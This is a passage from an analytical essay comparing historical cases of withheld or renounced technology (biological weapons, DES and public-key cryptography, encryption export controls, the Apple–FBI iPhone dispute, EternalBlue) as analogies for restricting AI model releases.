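Iraq and South Africa, which had both signed the convention, also ran smaller programmes after it opened for signature, and neither programme changed the course of a war. Iraq made biological weapons in the 1980s but did not use them in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq says it ended the programme that year, but many analysts think it continued until at least 1996, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. South Africa ran a chemical and biological programme from 1981 until about the end of apartheid, and covertly used biological agents against guerrillas.

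The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, writing for Rorotoko, notes that proliferation increased after the 1972 ban. According to A.T. Still University, the official American count was four states with offensive programmes when the convention was signed and ten by 1989. The second figure is uncertain. The university's list of the ten includes China twice, and *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) also gives a peak of ten but dates it to the late 1970s. American intelligence also badly underestimated the Soviet programme, which had tens of thousands of employees, so it was unlikely to count programmes of fifty people accurately.

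Even if the increase was real, the ban may not have caused it. South Africa was fighting insurgents, and Iraq had enemies on several sides. But if it was real, the treaty and the American example together were not enough to stop a government that wanted these weapons.

A more favourable reading is that nearly all other states kept to the norm. The convention had 189 members in 2025, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's count, and only about two dozen countries have had biological weapons programmes since 1900. Carus (2018) notes in a set of briefing slides, *Biological Weapons*, that these programmes were all highly secret even before the treaty made them illegal, and takes this as a sign of a strong taboo. The secrecy is decent evidence that governments expected to be ashamed, but these governments went ahead anyway, and they also had a military reason for secrecy, since a warned enemy can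 prepare.

By 2025 Carus, now writing with Cross, gave more weight to a more mundane explanation, that the weapons aren't much use. The only large-scale attacks were Japan's, in China during the Second World War. States will readily give up a weapon they think is useless, especially if they get diplomatic credit for it. Cross and Carus add that even if the norm has weakened in recent years, the number of programmes has not gone up. Their argument is slightly circular, because they infer that the weapons are useless partly from the fact that nobody uses them, which a strong taboo would also explain. But it does explain the American decision and the British one before it.

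The dates are some help in choosing between these readings. All the Western programmes had ended by the close of the 1960s, so the treaty can't be the reason they ended. The best evidence would be minutes from governments that considered having biological weapons and decided against it. Mentions of the treaty or the American example would favour the norm, while a simple lack of interest among the generals would favour Cross and Carus. Few such records are public. Another test will be possible if the weapons become easier to make or more useful while the norm stays roughly as strong as it is now. If more states then start programmes, disgust was never doing much to restrain them.

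For now, these weapons' low usefulness probably explains most of what other states did. The American renunciation may have helped slightly by making the treaty possible, but we cannot name with any confidence a state that would have built these weapons if the United States had kept its own.

### Were the weapons cheap to copy?

Meselson's argument depended on biological weapons being cheap, and the usual figures support that. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) cites a 1969 United Nations study that put the cost of causing civilian casualties over a square kilometre at about $1 with biological weapons, $600 with chemical weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $2,000 with conventional weapons. Koblentz notes in a footnote that the method behind these figures is unknown, so they should be treated with caution.

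What states actually spent is more informative. In 1991 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iraq's biological programme had cost $100–200 million. Congress's technology office thought that a simple production plant would cost about $10 million, or 5–10% of that, so the plant is a small part of the cost. Still, a single facility for making nuclear weapons material costs hundreds of millions, about as much as Iraq's whole biological programme.

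Iraq was not reproducing the American arsenal, so none of this was copying in the strict sense. The Soviet Union came closer. Leitenberg finds that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969. He also complains that the Pentagon was extremely careless in publishing technical details of its munitions in 1962 and 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design. The US government reclassified many of the reports in 2001, after they had circulated fairly freely for more than 35 years.

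Some of this material became public after the renunciation. A government may see less reason to guard the plans for a weapon it has given up, so renouncing a weapon can make it easier for others to copy.

But the state that did this copying was a superpower with thousands of its own weapons scientists. The scholars Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley question whether a weaker state or a terrorist group could do the same. They argue that making a working biological weapon depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and on teams that stay together long enough to develop it. Documents and samples don't transfer that knowledge, whereas a file of model weights may transfer some of it. If they are right, copying costs much more than the price of the equipment suggests, and premise 2 of the argument from cheap copying is weak for these weapons.

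The Soviet record mostly supports them. The Soviet Union spent nearly two decades and enormous resources on genetic engineering, but its stockpile in 1990 still consisted of traditional, unmodified strains. The Soviet collapse then left many weapons scientists poor, and Western officials feared that they would sell what they knew. Leitenberg concludes that virtually no proliferation occurred, but this could also be because there were few buyers, or because Western programmes to find the scientists civilian work succeeded.

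Aum Shinrikyo, the other standard case, was a Japanese sect with money, trained scientists and a real wish to kill large numbers of people, but its attempts to do so with biological weapons failed. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used a chemical weapon. Al-Qaeda was also interested in mass casualties, but Carus says it never got beyond initial research. Aum was a strange and badly run organisation, so its failure may have had as much to do with its leadership as with the difficulty of biology. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could fairly reply that bad management is part of their argument.

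Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the sharpest challenge to this view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND. They think that people have overstated the tacit-knowledge barrier, and that safety assessments which rely on it create false confidence. Their historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive. They also look at past efforts to write step-by-step instructions for laboratory work that people assume can't be written down. They conclude that words can convey much more of what a determined person needs than the tacit-knowledge thesis allows. They then questioned three AI models from 2024 about a test task in virology, found the guidance accurate, and conclude that such models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

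The Norwegian case is good evidence that amateurs can do difficult technical work from instructions. It is weaker evidence about biology, because it involved explosives rather than living organisms. A novice may also fail even with accurate guidance from a model. But the thesis is based on a time when a beginner who got stuck had only a document to consult. Asking a model what went wrong is much closer to asking a colleague, and models have improved a great deal since 2024. The Soviet and Aum cases are therefore better evidence of how hard copying used to be than of how hard it is now.

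### Publicity and the decision to build

Meselson would say that this dispute is about the easier half of the problem, since he thinks the harder step is a government's decision to have such weapons. The history since 1969 fits this fairly well, because far more governments could have made a crude weapon than ever tried. Aum shows, though, that deciding to make one isn't always enough.

If so, the concern is what might give someone the idea of building the weapons. Meselson says this is almost impossible to predict, and that the most one can do is keep the incentive low by making it clear that the weapons are unpredictable, might backfire and would bring bad consequences for whoever built them. He considers even that dangerous because a warning can give someone the idea, which is also why he kept most of his own papers private. He suspects that press articles about the threat may do more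 harm than good, and says he never wrote one.

Some evidence supports him. In 1970 an American army journal ran a lead article speculating about a new kind of biological weapon. It was one doctor's essay, but in the Soviet Union such an article in a military journal would almost always have had official approval, and Zilinskas thinks that Smirnov read it that way and used it. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily they could be made.

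However, keeping a warning secret can also keep it from people who could act on it. Brent and McKelvey's paper is just the sort of warning that Meselson would have kept private, but Brent and McKelvey also want AI developers to read it and test their models better before releasing them. In 1963 Meselson could take his warning privately to the few officials who mattered, and he later had lunch with Henry Kissinger. The people who now need to hear such a warning are spread across many companies and countries, and it is difficult to reach them all without telling everyone else.

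## Cryptography: discoveries kept secret and controls that failed

Nobody can say how much delay Meselson's private warnings caused. Cryptography, the making and breaking of ciphers, provides better evidence. Twice in the 1970s, people inside closed institutions kept a discovery secret and outsiders later published the same discovery, so we can measure the delay in years. The American government then tried to limit the spread of strong encryption that outsiders had already published, with much less success.

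### The attack that IBM kept to itself

In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM how to protect the messages between a cash dispenser and the bank's computer. A thief who tapped the line could record the message authorising a payment and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM's work on this problem led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and banks used widely. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, advised on the design.

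DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a secret 56-bit key and sixteen rounds. Each round combines half of the block with part of the key and feeds the result through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Anyone trying to trace a message through the rounds soon loses track of it, because unknown key bits enter at every round.

Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by tracing two messages at once. The attacker chooses a pair that differ in known places and gets the target machine to encrypt both. Adding the key flips the same bits in both, so their difference stays the same whatever the key is. The S-boxes change the difference, but they make some results more likely than others. In one S-box, a certain input difference leads to the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, when an even spread would give 2. The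 attacker chains likely steps like this across the rounds to predict a final difference. If a pair of encrypted messages has that difference, it probably took the predicted path, and that reveals something about the key.

IBM's designers knew all this by 1974. Twenty years later, one of them explained how they had defended against it in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). They made sure no output difference occurred for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, and they connected the S-boxes so that any path had to pass through many of them. Each S-box on the path cuts the attacker's chances to a quarter or less, so ten cut them to about one in a million. Breaking the full cipher this way would require the target to encrypt about 1.6 × 10^14 messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith reasonably calls infeasible.

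The government published the whole cipher, but after talks with the NSA the designers kept the reasons for their design secret. Publishing those reasons would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

Outsiders began to find differential cryptanalysis in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) then set out the general method, which could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC, and versions of up to fifteen rounds faster than trying every key. Secrecy had therefore kept the technique from outsiders for 14 to 16 years.

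That is a long time, given how many people were trying to break DES. Their focus on DES may explain the delay, because its designers had built it to resist this attack, so researchers who concentrated on it were unlikely to find the method. Den Boer was working on a different cipher.

IBM gave up only the publication of its discovery. It built the defence into a product that anyone could buy, so DES users lost very little. The secrecy harmed people who designed or relied on other ciphers, because they didn't know what to defend against. Biham and Shamir complain in their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, that the designers who came after DES relied on ad hoc arguments with no theoretical justification. From the NSA's point of view, the benefit of secrecy was that foreign ciphers stayed weak.

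The secrecy also made academics suspect that IBM and the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES, because nobody would explain some of the design choices. Coppersmith wrote partly to refute them. He was defending his own work, but it's hard to fake resistance to an attack that outsiders had not yet discovered. Still, the academics had good reason to be suspicious. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports, from declassified documents, that the NSA tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise cut the work of trying them all by a factor of 256. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, publicly denied that the agency had weakened DES. He now says the aim was a cipher that would protect companies from their competitors but not from a country determined to break it.

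### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and armies struggled to distribute all the keys they needed. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, assumed like everyone else that a shared key was unavoidable. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report on a proposed scheme in which the person receiving a call would add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, and the callers would not need to share a key.

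In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering whether ordinary encryption could work without the sender and receiver first sharing a secret key. He proved in a few minutes that it was possible in theory, but his proof used tables too large to build. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret, and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the primes, which are extremely hard to work out from the product if they are large enough.

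Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret number over a line that anyone can tap. Suppose the public numbers are 5 and 23. One person secretly picks 6, divides 5^6 by 23, and sends the remainder, 8. The other secretly picks 15, divides 5^15 by 23, and sends the remainder, 19. The first person then raises 19 to the power 6, the second raises 8 to the power 15, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, but neither secret number. Anyone could work out secrets this small by trial and error, but that becomes impractical when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

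Academics soon discovered all three ideas independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and the key exchange, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published the method using primes, now called RSA.

| Idea | Secret GCHQ paper | Public paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
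| A method based on large primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap is misleadingly short, because Williamson wrote up the idea long after having it.

GCHQ kept public-key encryption secret for the same reason as its other cryptography. Ellis explains that most scientists publish because their work gains value by spreading, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. GCHQ also seems to have done little with the discovery. In the speech *Front doors and strong locks* (2016), Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, attributes this to the high cost of computing in the early years. GCHQ may have used the idea somewhere, since Ellis declined to discuss applications, but according to Asecuritysite's *So who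 invented public key encryption?* (2019), he told Diffie that the academics had done much more with it.

The NSA was still unimpressed after the academics had published. In internal NSA lectures from 1981, the speaker was not yet prepared to call the technique "a wave of the future". He complained that the keys would need about a thousand bits, that one error would make a whole message unreadable, and that impostors could easily join a conversation.

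This was secrecy rather than renunciation, even though GCHQ left the idea largely unused. The delay probably did the public little harm, since few people in the early 1970s had computers that needed to exchange secrets. But GCHQ did not publish the papers until December 1997, two decades after the idea had become public elsewhere. Those extra years of secrecy can't have protected the technique, and they deprived three people of credit for one of the most important inventions in the field.

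IBM's secret lasted about four times as long as Cocks's, which would have been hard to predict in 1974. Ellis had thought encryption without a shared key was so obviously impossible that nobody had any reason to look for it. But Hellman saw that computers and communications were merging and that private companies would need cryptography. That need gave outsiders a reason to look for what GCHQ had already found.

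### Controls on other people's discoveries

The NSA regarded the Diffie–Hellman technique as classified, even though its inventors had used no classified material. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that publishing such research could break arms export laws. The Institute had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. Meyer gave only a home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

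Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that if he lost in court, the university could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students were due to present papers at the symposium, but on the lawyer's advice, Hellman presented the papers himself while the students stood beside him on stage. The letter frightened people but did not delay the research.

Other attempts had little more success. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after about two months of bad publicity. Inman's staff drafted a law that would have let a board restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for offenders, but it never became law. The NSA also reviewed grant applications, including the one that funded RSA. It approved that application because the wording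 was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat", according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs. About 7,000 people then wrote to MIT for a copy of the results.

Inman had more success with persuasion. A study group of academics and an NSA lawyer proposed that researchers send their papers to the agency when they submitted them to journals. Researchers could ignore the agency's advice. Davida was the only member of the group to object. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA had by then handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and that both were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. But the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through.

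Review was practical partly because the field was tiny. Wallerstein counts a few dozen researchers, publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had people who could understand them. Accounts of what happened later differ. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says the reviews began in 1980 (others say 1981) and were still going on. Inman remembers the system breaking down after about a decade because cryptography had so many new uses. Both could be true if the scheme still formally existed after most researchers had stopped using it.

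Voluntary review is the closest thing to renunciation in this episode, since researchers agreed to let someone ask them to hold back. But it required very little of them, so we can't infer from it whether they would have given up an important result.

The export rules were imposed by American law, which treated encryption as a munition. Exporters generally needed a weapons licence for products with keys longer than 40 bits, so American companies sold weaker software abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a DES key has 65,536 times as many. Foreigners could still get DES because the government had published it. An internal NSA history cites a 1994 study that counted 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries.

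Software was even harder to contain. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong public-key encryption. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet and could not be recalled. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting munitions without a licence, then dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges.

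Meanwhile Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher along with its source code, the instructions a programmer writes. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its ruling to let a larger group of judges rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. In 2000 a different appeals court also held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

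Despite these rulings, the government can still regulate code. The Supreme Court never considered whether code is speech, and the government can restrict even protected speech if it has a strong enough reason. The judges also did not have to decide whether a file of model weights, which nobody writes or reads the way programmers write and read source code, would count as speech.

In 1993 the White House proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let officials with legal authority recover the key. Almost everyone who submitted written comments opposed it. The government adopted it anyway as a voluntary standard, and AT&T put it in a telephone, but the chip never came into wide use.

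In 2000 the Clinton administration removed most restrictions on exporting retail and open-source encryption. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA came to support looser export controls in the late 1990s, and one part of the agency had already begun working quietly to make civilian networks more secure.

The export controls delayed strong encryption for some foreign users more than others. A foreign spy or criminal who wanted it could get PGP almost as soon as an American could, while a foreign customer who used whatever came with American software might have had weak encryption until 2000. As in Commey's model of withheld AI systems, a control can hold back ordinary users more than the adversaries it is aimed at. The NSA may still have considered this a partial success, because most people never look for better encryption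 and their messages stayed easier to read.

### What the agencies lost and what others gained

The security agencies had a serious case. The NSA lectures of 1981 predict that if first-class American mathematicians studied ciphers in public, they would teach other countries to protect messages that the United States was reading. The lecturer thought the Soviet Union already knew much of this, but other countries could learn a great deal. These countries were in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Some NSA staff thought even arguing with academics would be harmful, because it might remind Third World governments to buy better machines.

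More recently the agencies have worried about terrorists and criminals who use the same encrypted services as everyone else. Hannigan points out that police investigating a known suspect may need an answer within hours and can't wait for a clever technical solution. He opposes banning encryption or requiring back doors, and wants companies and governments to work out ways to provide access within limits set by legislators. He admits that this leaves the hard part unsolved, and says governments will sometimes have to accept that they cannot get access.

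Hellman had argued the opposite to Stanford's lawyer in 1977. He said that secret cryptography had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but that businesses now needed cryptography too, and computers were making mass surveillance possible. He therefore considered weak commercial encryption itself a threat to national security. Some people inside the NSA agreed with at least part of this. The codebreaker Frank Rowlett had argued since the war that protecting one's own communications mattered more in the long run than reading the enemy's.

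Inman now largely agrees with Hellman. He says that foreigners adopted encryption much more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA lost less than he had feared. If he had to decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to industry, and he mentions the theft of F-35 fighter designs as an example of the harm poor security causes. His account is strong evidence because he is admitting that his own fears were exaggerated. But it mostly concerns the early decades, while Hannigan was describing a time when ordinary phones and apps had strong encryption built in.

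Hellman's predictions turned out well, but he regrets how he reached his decision. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that in the heat of the dispute he had followed his ego instead of trying to work out what was right. A researcher with an equally strong desire to publish could easily be wrong about a more dangerous discovery.

Encryption was very easy to copy, and the government could not contain it once it was published. But the argument for renunciation also depends on premise 4, that the harm from many holders exceeds the maker's gain. This was probably false for society as a whole, because encryption becomes more useful as more people have it. A bank can't protect its customers' payments if only the bank has the software, and easy copying made it possible to put encryption in every browser. Public-key methods now underlie most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet, and in 2020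 the US government admitted Diffie to its Cryptologic Hall of Honor.

In the inequality p × h × d > B, this means that h, the yearly harm from other holders, can be negative. If other people's use of a technology does 4 units more good than harm each year, keeping it from them for nine years loses 36 units of net benefit, and a longer delay loses more. The NSA saw h as positive because its job was to read foreign messages, and each new user of encryption made that job harder. Hellman saw h as negative because banks, businesses and private citizens needed protection. They could agree on how easily encryption would spread and still disagree about whether to publish it.

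The same reasoning fits differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers, less well. Publishing it helped both attackers and defenders. People designing new ciphers could use it immediately, but people with vulnerable equipment had to replace that equipment, which could take a long time. When Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the American government was still using some encoding machines from soon after the Second World War.

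## Two software tools: one Apple refused to write, one the NSA lost

In 1982 an agency with a weak encoding machine had to buy a new one. Now a software company can repair hundreds of millions of devices over the internet within days, so a leaked tool for attacking software doesn't have to stay dangerous for long. In 2016 Apple refused to write software for breaking into its own phones, arguing that it would endanger all of them. The NSA had already written a tool for breaking into Windows computers, and in 2017 that tool spread, with very expensive results.

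### What the court wanted

On 2 December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The next day the FBI seized an iPhone 5C that the county had issued to one of them, Syed Farook. The FBI could not simply try every numeric passcode, because the phone imposed longer and longer delays between guesses and could erase its data after ten wrong ones.

In February 2016 a magistrate at the US District Court for the Central District of California told Apple to remove these obstacles. *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) called for software that would disable the erasing, let the FBI submit guesses electronically, and add no delay beyond what the hardware imposed. At the phone's hardware speed of roughly 80 milliseconds a guess, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under fifteen minutes.

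The FBI could not write this software itself, because an iPhone runs only an operating system that carries Apple's digital signature, and only Apple has the signing key. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, according to the motion quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread, Apple Response* (2016).

That is at most 40 weeks of one person's time, which is very little for Apple, so Premise 1 of the argument from cheap copying looks false here. But even a very rich rival could not have made the same tool without the signing key, so the key blocked rivals as a high development cost usually does.

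### One phone or any phone

In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), Apple objected that once the software existed, the technique would work again and again "on any number of devices." The company called the software "too dangerous to create" and compared it to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks.

In *We Could Not Look the Survivors in the Eye*, FBI director James Comey (2016) denied wanting to "set a master key loose on the land". The *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, 2016) gave technical reasons why the software would not be one. Apple would write the unique identifier of Farook's phone into the software. Changing the identifier to attack another phone would invalidate the signature, and that phone would refuse to run the software. The file also never had to leave Apple, because the FBI could send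 its guesses over a remote connection. Apple already guarded its source code and signing key, and the lawyers argued that if it could guard those, "it can guard this."

Apple (2016) replied in court on 15 March that this was not how it makes software. It writes a single operating system for all phones of a given model and adds the identifier during installation. Writing the tool would be the hard part. Once it existed, Apple or "a malicious actor with sufficient access" could adapt it to another phone of the same model in minutes.

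These claims are compatible. A thief who stole only the finished file would have had a tool that worked on only one phone, which was already in an FBI laboratory. Princeton CITP's *Apple, the FBI, and the San Bernadino iPhone* (2016) also says Apple could build in that limit. But the limit would not constrain Apple, an intruder who could use Apple's signing system, or a court that ordered Apple to make another tool.

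The tool was most likely to be reused through the courts. Comey had written that the case was not about setting a precedent, but four days later he conceded that the ruling could "be instructive for other courts" (The Intercept, 2016). He also told Congress that the FBI would "of course" go back to court for other phones. Apple would then have had to keep the tool and a staff to run it. It could not easily have destroyed the tool between cases, because defendants are entitled to challenge the methods used against them, and the records kept for that purpose could help someone rebuild it. Apple's prediction of repeated use was therefore better supported than its claim that the file itself was a master key.

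Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, took Apple's side. Vanian (2016), in *Former Homeland Security Chief Talks Apple, FBI, And Encryption*, reports that he compared writing the software to "creating a bacterial biological weapon" that criminals could also use. The comparison fits the fear that the software would leak, but it is misleading about what would happen afterwards because, unlike a bacterium, the software would need Apple's signature to spread to a second phone.

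Apple's refusal also hurt the FBI much more than it hurt Apple. In the inequality p × h × d > B, the benefit B would have gone to the investigators, while most of the harm h would have fallen on Apple's customers. The government accused Apple of protecting its marketing. Apple answered that none of its roughly 1,800 advertisements since 2014 had promoted the iPhone's ability to keep the police out. That doesn't fully answer the accusation, because a company can profit from a reputation for security without advertising that ability. But B may not have been large even for the FBI. San Bernardino's own police chief thought there was a reasonably good chance that the phone held nothing of value.

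### The contractor

The court never had to decide. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way in. A week later it said the FBI had the data, and the court withdrew its order.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) reconstructs how this happened. The FBI unit that handled phones in criminal cases had looked for a method and failed to find one. Another unit, which broke into computers using classified techniques, had its own contractors, but its chief believed policy barred him from using such techniques in criminal cases, and he said nobody had asked him. On 11 February, five days before the order, he heard a manager appeal for "any kind of solution" and started calling contractors. He knew one of them had been working on the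 problem for many months and was almost 90% finished, and he asked it to hurry. The contractor came forward on 16 March and demonstrated its method four days later.

By Apple's own estimate, it would have finished the tool between 1 and 15 March if it had started work on the day of the order. The FBI had got into the phone by 28 March, so Apple's refusal delayed this search by roughly two to four weeks.

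Even that figure may depend on the dispute. In a letter quoted by SecurityWeek, Comey wrote that the litigation had "stimulated creative people around the world" to look for a way in. The contractor had begun long before the litigation, so publicity can't fully explain its progress, but the FBI's search for help evidently did speed up the last 10% of the work. The inspector general found no evidence that the FBI already had a method while Comey was telling Congress it had none, but he did find that poor communication had delayed the search. According to a colleague, the chief of the criminal unit was "definitely not happy" that the case against Apple could no longer go ahead.

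The contractor's tool was also different from the one Apple had refused to write. *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist's iPhone* (Schneier, 2021) cites the Washington Post's finding that the contractor was Azimuth Security, an Australian company. One of its researchers had found a flaw in code from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that Apple used for accessories plugged into the phone, and a colleague combined it with other techniques. BGR's *The True Story Of How The FBI Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's iPhone* reports that the FBI paid $900,000, and that Mozilla fixed the flaw about a month after the phone was opened, without knowing that anyone had used it.

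A flaw like this works for a short and unpredictable time. Apple's signed software would not have relied on a coding mistake, so nobody could have made it useless by accident. Apple's refusal delayed access to one old phone by a few weeks, but it could have delayed dependable access to later models for much longer. People who cite the case to prove that refusing is pointless count only the first delay.

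### Later leaks, and a British demand

The government had thought it implausible that code kept at Apple would leak, and there is no public sign that Apple's signing key has ever leaked. Companies that sell hacking tools to governments have been worse at keeping their tools secret, and Azimuth's successor is the most awkward example.

According to Lawfare, Azimuth and another firm, Linchpin Labs, became L3Harris Trenchant. Peter Williams rose to be its general manager. Over three years, he stole from the company eight components of hacking tools meant only for the United States and selected allies, and sold them to a Russian broker whose advertised customers include the Russian government. Prosecutors said the tools could have given access to millions of devices. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S.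 Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the company's loss at $35 million.

A week later, researchers described Coruna, a kit for attacking iPhones that may have come from a leaked American government framework. CyberScoop reports that they traced it from a spyware vendor's customer to Russian hackers and then to Chinese criminals, and called this the first mass-scale attack on iPhones. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that L3Harris probably built it. The Justice Department has not named the tools that Williams sold, so Coruna may not have been among them.

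This is fairly strong evidence that p, the chance of a leak, is high for tools that many people handle. It is weaker evidence that a tool kept inside Apple would have leaked, though each new court order would have made Apple's position a little more like Trenchant's.

Britain tried a different approach in 2025, when it served Apple with a secret notice requiring it to keep the ability to read what people store in iCloud, its online backup service. Apple offered an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, that leaves the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple can't read the backups even if a court orders it to. Apple responded to the notice by withdrawing the feature in Britain (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Apple had refused to weaken its product in 2016, but withdrawing this feature made British users' backups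 easier to read without Apple having to write anything new.

According to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026), the government later narrowed its demand to British users, and Apple challenged that too. On 19 November 2026 a tribunal confirmed that the notice existed and found that the government had not shown that admitting it would damage national security. A hearing on whether the notice is lawful is expected in the first half of 2027 (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

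### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. It let an attacker run programs on a distant computer without a password and without anyone there clicking on anything. The NSA found it very useful. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years, and one compared it to fishing with dynamite. They also said that colleagues had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft.

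Nixon had given up a weapon that his government hardly wanted. The NSA badly wanted this one, and kept it despite those worries.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing and auctioning stolen NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and from then on anyone could download it.

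Criminals and governments were using EternalBlue within weeks. On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that used it to copy itself from computer to computer, locked the files on each one, and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. The English health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. A British researcher noticed that the program checked for a certain web address before running. He registered the address, and most copies stopped. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

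NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers, whom the same governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the files. It soon spread from Ukraine to multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug company Merck, and the White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

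EternalBlue did not cause all of that damage, and the damage figures are rough. NotPetya also used a second stolen NSA tool and harvested passwords from the machines it infected, so a single unpatched computer could let it into a network of patched ones. Even so, a tool the NSA had built to spy on selected targets ended up shutting down hospitals and ports that the agency had no interest in.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. If anything, the comparison understates the problem. The Shadow Brokers' file gave a working copy of the tool to everyone who downloaded it, whereas a stolen missile is still only one missile. The military would also know that a missile was missing, while the NSA still had its own copy of the tool.

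Opponents may be able to copy a hacking tool without stealing it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group was using versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after watching an attack. An agency that uses such a tool against a capable opponent risks letting the opponent copy it.

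### Deciding whether to tell the maker

The United States has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to use a software flaw or get it repaired. It dates from around 2010, and the White House published its rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry.

An agency that finds or buys a flaw unknown to the software's maker must report it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies say whether they have a stake in it. A board from about ten departments and agencies then decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying, policing or military use, and votes if it can't agree. Members are supposed to consider how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely adversaries are to learn of the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. Every year the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret. In 2023 the government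 disclosed 39 flaws, including ten that it had considered in earlier years, but it does not publish the number it keeps.

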